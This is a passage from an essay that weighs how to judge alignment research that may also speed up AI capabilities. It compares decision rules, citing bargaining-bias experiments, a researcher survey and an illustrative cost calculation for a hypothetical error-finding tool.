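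Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that this kind of reasoning became common across the field. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. Ngo remembers people defending it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that models that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

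Ngo's other main example is the argument from overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused potential, such as cheap computing power, that developers could later exploit all at once. People argued that using it up early would make later progress slower and safer. Different people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each assuming that some other limit would still hold progress back. If all of them succeed, few limits remain. Ngo's complaint is that people who said they wanted to avoid speeding up AI kept finding reasons to do so. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding it up was bad for the world.

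### Experiments on self-serving judgement

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with two colleagues, measured a similar bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

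When the students learned their roles before reading the evidence, those playing the motorcyclist guessed $18,555 more on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was $6,936 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

A follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (1997), tested a remedy in which some students listed the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The gap fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the failure rate from 35% to 4%. In other work, the same researchers found that telling people about the bias did not reduce the gap.

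The experiments used a lawsuit with play money, which is very different from a research grant, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But they suggest that knowing about motivated reasoning isn't enough to protect evaluators from it. Evaluators should estimate as many inputs as possible before they know which values would lead to the project's approval. For example, the relative size of the two fields doesn't depend on the error-finder, so someone who has never heard of it could supply that figure. The team should also write down the best case against its own project before it calculates anything.

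### What a bias does not show

A researcher who wants a project to be good may still be right that it is. Evidence of bias is a reason to check the researcher's estimates more carefully, and perhaps to trust them less, but an evaluator still has to find out whether they are wrong.

Caution can distort judgement too. One commenter on dual-use research expected optimists to do too much of it and cautious people to do too little, and added that having stayed out of AI development would be little comfort if AGI arrived without good alignment plans. In the debate over jobs at AI companies, critics suggested that people believe in prosaic alignment because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid work without guilt. A defender replied that one could just as easily accuse theorists of wanting a pleasant charity job away from the competition in mainstream machine learning.

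Still, the incentives are probably not equal. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 the group discussed how language models might benefit from space to work through problems, and how software built around them could make them better agents. It saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities, published nothing about them and carried on with theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thought that a version of the group that had pursued the ideas might have grown and made its members richer or more famous. (Its funding has improved since 2026.)

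In some circles, people are instead under pressure to avoid capabilities work. One participant in the same discussion wrote that working on capabilities at an AI company badly damages a person's reputation among the people around them. An evaluator should therefore ask what the team would gain or lose by going ahead. The usual suspicion is justified for a team that needs a publication or a product to survive.

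### What alignment researchers said

The best available evidence on what alignment researchers think about these trades comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom they recruited by posting on LessWrong. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", respondents rated two statements about capabilities:

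| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." | About 70% |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." | About 65% |

The percentages come from *The case for a negative alignment tax*, in which AE Studio used the survey to support its own argument for methods that advance both fields.

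Respondents also predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer, and they expected it to be much more hostile to capabilities work than it was. But they predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, so the error was not a general failure to understand the field.

Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to speed it up much. That may be right, but the survey didn't ask for reasons. Roughly two-thirds of respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development, so most of them cared how fast it moves.

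The survey offers little support for an equal trade. Almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so someone who demanded ten units of alignment for each unit of capabilities could still reject the first statement. The respondents were also volunteers, and many of them do this kind of work. The bargaining experiments give some reason to discount their approval of it.

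The misprediction may matter more than the percentages, because researchers who wrongly expect their colleagues to disapprove have a reason to keep quiet about a project's side effects. If they do, nobody outside the team can check the estimates. The survey is two and a half years old, and attitudes may have changed since the disputes of 2026.

### Accepting projects above a set ratio

The simplest rule is to approve every project whose ratio of alignment to capabilities progress exceeds some fixed number. Under the one-for-one argument, this number is one. A ratio rule allows valuable alignment work that also speeds up capabilities, and it lets a funder judge different teams by the same standard.

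It is also easy to abuse. Raising three inputs from 50% to 80% each quadruples the error-finder's alignment gain, so a project that should fail by a factor of three can pass. A funder could respond by requiring four times the break-even rate, but this works only if someone outside the team estimates the inputs. Otherwise, teams that know the threshold can adjust their estimates until they meet it, much as Jim Babcock predicts.

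Even with perfect inputs, a project that meets the threshold may achieve very little. One LessWrong commenter rejected the aim of improving the ratio because a better ratio is not enough to keep people alive. The earlier table of repeated one-for-one trades also suggested this.

### Minimising externalities

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside propose the stricter rule that safety researchers should choose work that affects general capabilities as little as possible, and should prove this with measurements. They use "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning, prediction and following instructions, as opposed to skill at a single application like climate modelling.

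Hendrycks defended this in a discussion with Christiano under the Altman interview, using the distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action good, and a decision procedure, which is the rule people follow in practice. A driver's real aim may be to avoid accidents, but "keep to the speed limit" is a safer instruction than "go as fast as you judge safe". Hendrycks accepts that the ratio of safety to capabilities is what matters in the end. But given uncertainty, motivated reasoning and competition between companies, he thinks people who aim directly at a good ratio will do worse than people who aim for minimal externalities.

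Hendrycks and Woodside think researchers can meet this standard in more than a dozen areas. In anomaly detection, more accurate image models tend to score better, but extending that trend to perfect accuracy would give a detection score of only about 88%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. Researchers therefore need other ways to improve detection.

Sometimes a team can divide a goal and pursue only the safer parts. Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (stating them with the right confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model actually believes). They count calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capabilities goal. The error-finder's team could likewise develop the explanations and leave out the fast scoring.

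Christiano objected that this rule would exclude too much research. Unreliable models and confident falsehoods keep companies from using AI in many products, so research that fixes these faults will make AI more valuable. Anyone who refuses all such work gives up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. Hendrycks replied that making a product more valuable is not the same as raising its general capabilities. Better safety might bring some dangerous systems sooner by making people more willing to deploy them, but Hendrycks and Woodside consider this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. They add that anyone who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing AI risk, because that also attracts investment.

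The history of ChatGPT is evidence against part of this reply, because a project could pass the measurement and still do harm by attracting investment. Hendrycks blames OpenAI's work on InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward and sending billions of dollars into AI. InstructGPT would have failed his rule, under which following instructions is a general capability, but a safety method that attracted investors in some other way might pass.

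The rule's great advantage is that an outsider can check it by comparing how models trained with and without the error-finder do on reasoning tests. The result depends much less on the team's hopes than an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside would also allow exceptions if safety research eventually became impossible without capability gains, but every team that wants an exception will be tempted to say that this has already happened.

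### Ignoring small externalities

Christiano's alternative is to estimate the harm and disregard it when it is small. He would judge a project by

safety progress − X × time lost,

where X is the harm done by each unit of lost time. This is a difference and not a ratio, so a project with large benefits can pass despite some side effects. Christiano said that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations to support the emphasis on externalities, and his estimate that the whole safety field speeds up progress by under 1% suggests that most projects have little to worry about. He also thought that most of the good arguments for firm moral rules don't apply to this choice.

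He is much more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner to study them, because that increase in capabilities is deliberate and much larger. Researchers could do most of that work later, when the models exist anyway, and they tend to overvalue being the first to get the easy results. Meanwhile, they can work on whatever suits present models. He would also object to a company generating excitement to help itself, but not to the safety research that made its product viable. His example of good behaviour was Anthropic, which trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT early on and used it for research with almost no publicity.

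If people estimate benefits and harms honestly, this is the best of the rules, because it doesn't reject a large benefit to avoid a trivial harm. Its weakness is that people decide for themselves which harms are trivial. Ngo compares such arguments to a plan for timing a stock market bubble. An adviser who admits that the market is overvalued, but promises to sell your shares just before the crash, may manage it. Most people should still refuse, because success depends on predicting the decisions of many others who are making the same plan.

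Ngo therefore wants the community to assume by default that people who appeal to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals are rationalising, unless they have shown a great deal of integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A commenter called Lukas would rather people did their best to reason about what would happen, even though some rationalisation is inevitable, than have norms so strict that they rule out many good plans.

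Lukas has the better case for making such estimates, because refusing a project also requires guessing what would happen without it. But Ngo is more persuasive about who should make them. The error-finder's team can explain why it thinks others are close to the same capabilities result, but someone else should turn that explanation into a percentage.

### Doing the work but limiting publication

A team can also go ahead with a project and restrict who learns about it. Soares supported some theoretical work on the condition that researchers not publish large advances that would bring AGI closer. He thought unusual research rarely speeds up AI but might do so by a lot, while mainstream research is more likely to speed it up by a little. He wanted both kinds of researcher to be careful. His institute made its research private by default.

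Interpretability has been the main test of this idea. Hendrycks could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research, and he regarded the area as reliably beneficial. Christiano thought the externalities were often far from zero, especially for work that gives real insight into what models are doing. Another participant pointed to *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced a new language model design and tested it on a task borrowed from interpretability. The paper is evidence that interpretability can inspire new designs, but not that it has improved a leading model.

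Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took a middle position in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. A commenter elsewhere went further and proposed that alignment researchers "go dark" once they felt they were making progress. The researchers would sign confidentiality agreements, keep a central list of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps use a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient.

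The harm could be greater than that. Publishing lets other scientists find mistakes, though this can take years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. An alignment method that only a dozen people have seen may contain a similar error, and a mistaken belief that a system is safe could be worse than having no method.

Secrecy also does little good if the people keeping the secret are the ones most able to misuse it. An AI company that withholds the error-finder can still train its own next model with it. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, uses nearly the opposite test. He asks whether he would be glad to see his research published and available to every AI developer. If so, that is good evidence that he isn't doing the work mainly to help Anthropic beat its rivals. Marks admits that he has published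 less recently, which he calls "maybe a bad sign". Some of the work was too routine to publish, some involved confidential details of Anthropic's training, and some also made models more commercially valuable.

The two tests deal with different dangers. Limiting publication keeps a result from the rest of the field, and Marks's test detects work that serves one company. An independent team can reasonably limit publication, but a team inside a leading company should have to explain why the result is too dangerous for other developers and safe for its own company to have.

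### Outside review and commitments made in advance

All four rules work better if someone outside the team supplies the inputs. Suppose a funder receives ten projects like the error-finder. Nine would each lengthen alignment's lead by 1.5 days, and the tenth would attract so much investment that it shortened the lead by 21 days. Funding all ten would gain 13.5 days but lose 21, and rejecting all ten would gain nothing. If a reviewer approves the nine good projects, the programme does good on average as long as the reviewer has a better than 36% chance of rejecting the tenth.

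Finding such a reviewer is hard. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* warns that predicting dual use depends on specific models of technology and society, with few general rules, so a reviewer has to know the subject. The people who know it best often do similar work and share the team's view of it. A funder could use two reviewers, one from alignment and one who understands the market for AI products, and have them write down their estimates before they talk to each other or see the team's estimates. Reviewers also have a bias toward rejecting projects, because they may be blamed for approving a harmful one, while few people will notice if they turn down a good one. The funder should therefore ask them for estimates and make the decision itself.

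A team can also commit itself before it knows its results. Ngo recommends that people publish the beliefs their decisions depend on, and later either admit that events have disproved those beliefs or say clearly that their reasons have changed. Ngo prefers that individuals do this under their own names, because group statements tend to leave nobody responsible.

For the error-finder, the commitment might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

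- With the tool's explanations, reviewers will catch at least 30% more of the errors planted for them than they catch without it.
- Training on filtered solutions will raise a model's reasoning scores by no more than two points.
- None of the potential customers who see an early version will say that it would let them give agents work that people do now.

If any of these predictions fails, the team releases the tool only to outside testers until the reviewers make new estimates. A commitment written after the results are known would be worth much less, because the team could choose thresholds it had already met.

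A team can still break such a promise when the results are exciting. A funder can make that harder by holding back part of the grant until the reviewers approve the release, or by giving someone outside the team control over the version that is fast enough to filter training data. Inside a company, the safety team might not control what happens to its work, so the commitment has to come from whoever does.

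### The error-finder with three sets of inputs

Most of the earlier steps fit into one calculation. The shares s, f_A and f_C are the same as before, and p is again the chance that parallel work is the bottleneck. Here c counts only the capabilities units a year that affect when dangerous AI arrives, k is the factor by which new investment multiplies the capabilities effect, and L is the expected loss of slowdown in days. With one unit of progress on each side and 20 units of alignment progress a year, alignment's lead changes by

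365 × (s × p × f_A/20 − k × f_C/c) − L days.

All the inputs in the table are illustrative. The last column gives the change in the lead when one input takes its unfavourable value and the others stay at their middling values.

| | Favourable | Middling | Unfavourable | Change in lead if only this input is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment result that carries over (s) | 80% | 50% | 20% | +0.2 days |
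| Chance that parallel work is the bottleneck (p) | 80% | 50% | 20% | +0.2 days |
| Alignment result that is additional (f_A) | 80% | 50% | 20% | +0.2 days |
| Capabilities result that is additional (f_C) | 25% | 50% | 100% | +1.1 days |
| Capabilities units a year that matter (c) | 400 | 400 | 40 | −2.6 days |
| Effect of new investment (k) | × 1 | × 1 | × 10 | −2.6 days |
| Days of slowdown lost (L) | 0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | −1.1 days |
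| **Alignment ready sooner by** | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 0.1 days | |
| **Dangerous AI sooner by** | 0.2 days | 0.5 days | 91 days | |
| **Change in alignment's lead** | +9.1 days | +1.5 days | −94 days | |

The error-finder passes with favourable and middling inputs and fails badly with unfavourable ones. The inputs are very unlikely to all be unfavourable, so the last column is more useful than the total of −94 days.

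Any one of three inputs can reverse the middling verdict. The project fails if fewer than about 92 capabilities units a year affect when dangerous AI arrives, if new investment multiplies the capabilities effect by more than about 4.4, or if the expected loss of slowdown exceeds about 1.8 days. None of the three alignment inputs can reverse the verdict alone, but setting any two of them to 20% does, and the lead then shrinks by 0.4 days.

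Estimates of the effect on investment have the widest range. With the multiplier of 50 used earlier for a ChatGPT-like breakthrough, the middle case changes from a gain of 1.5 days to a loss of about 21 days, so a 7% chance of such a reaction is enough to cancel the expected benefit. An outsider should estimate the effect on investment, because the team can't run an experiment to learn how investors will react and it hopes to impress them.
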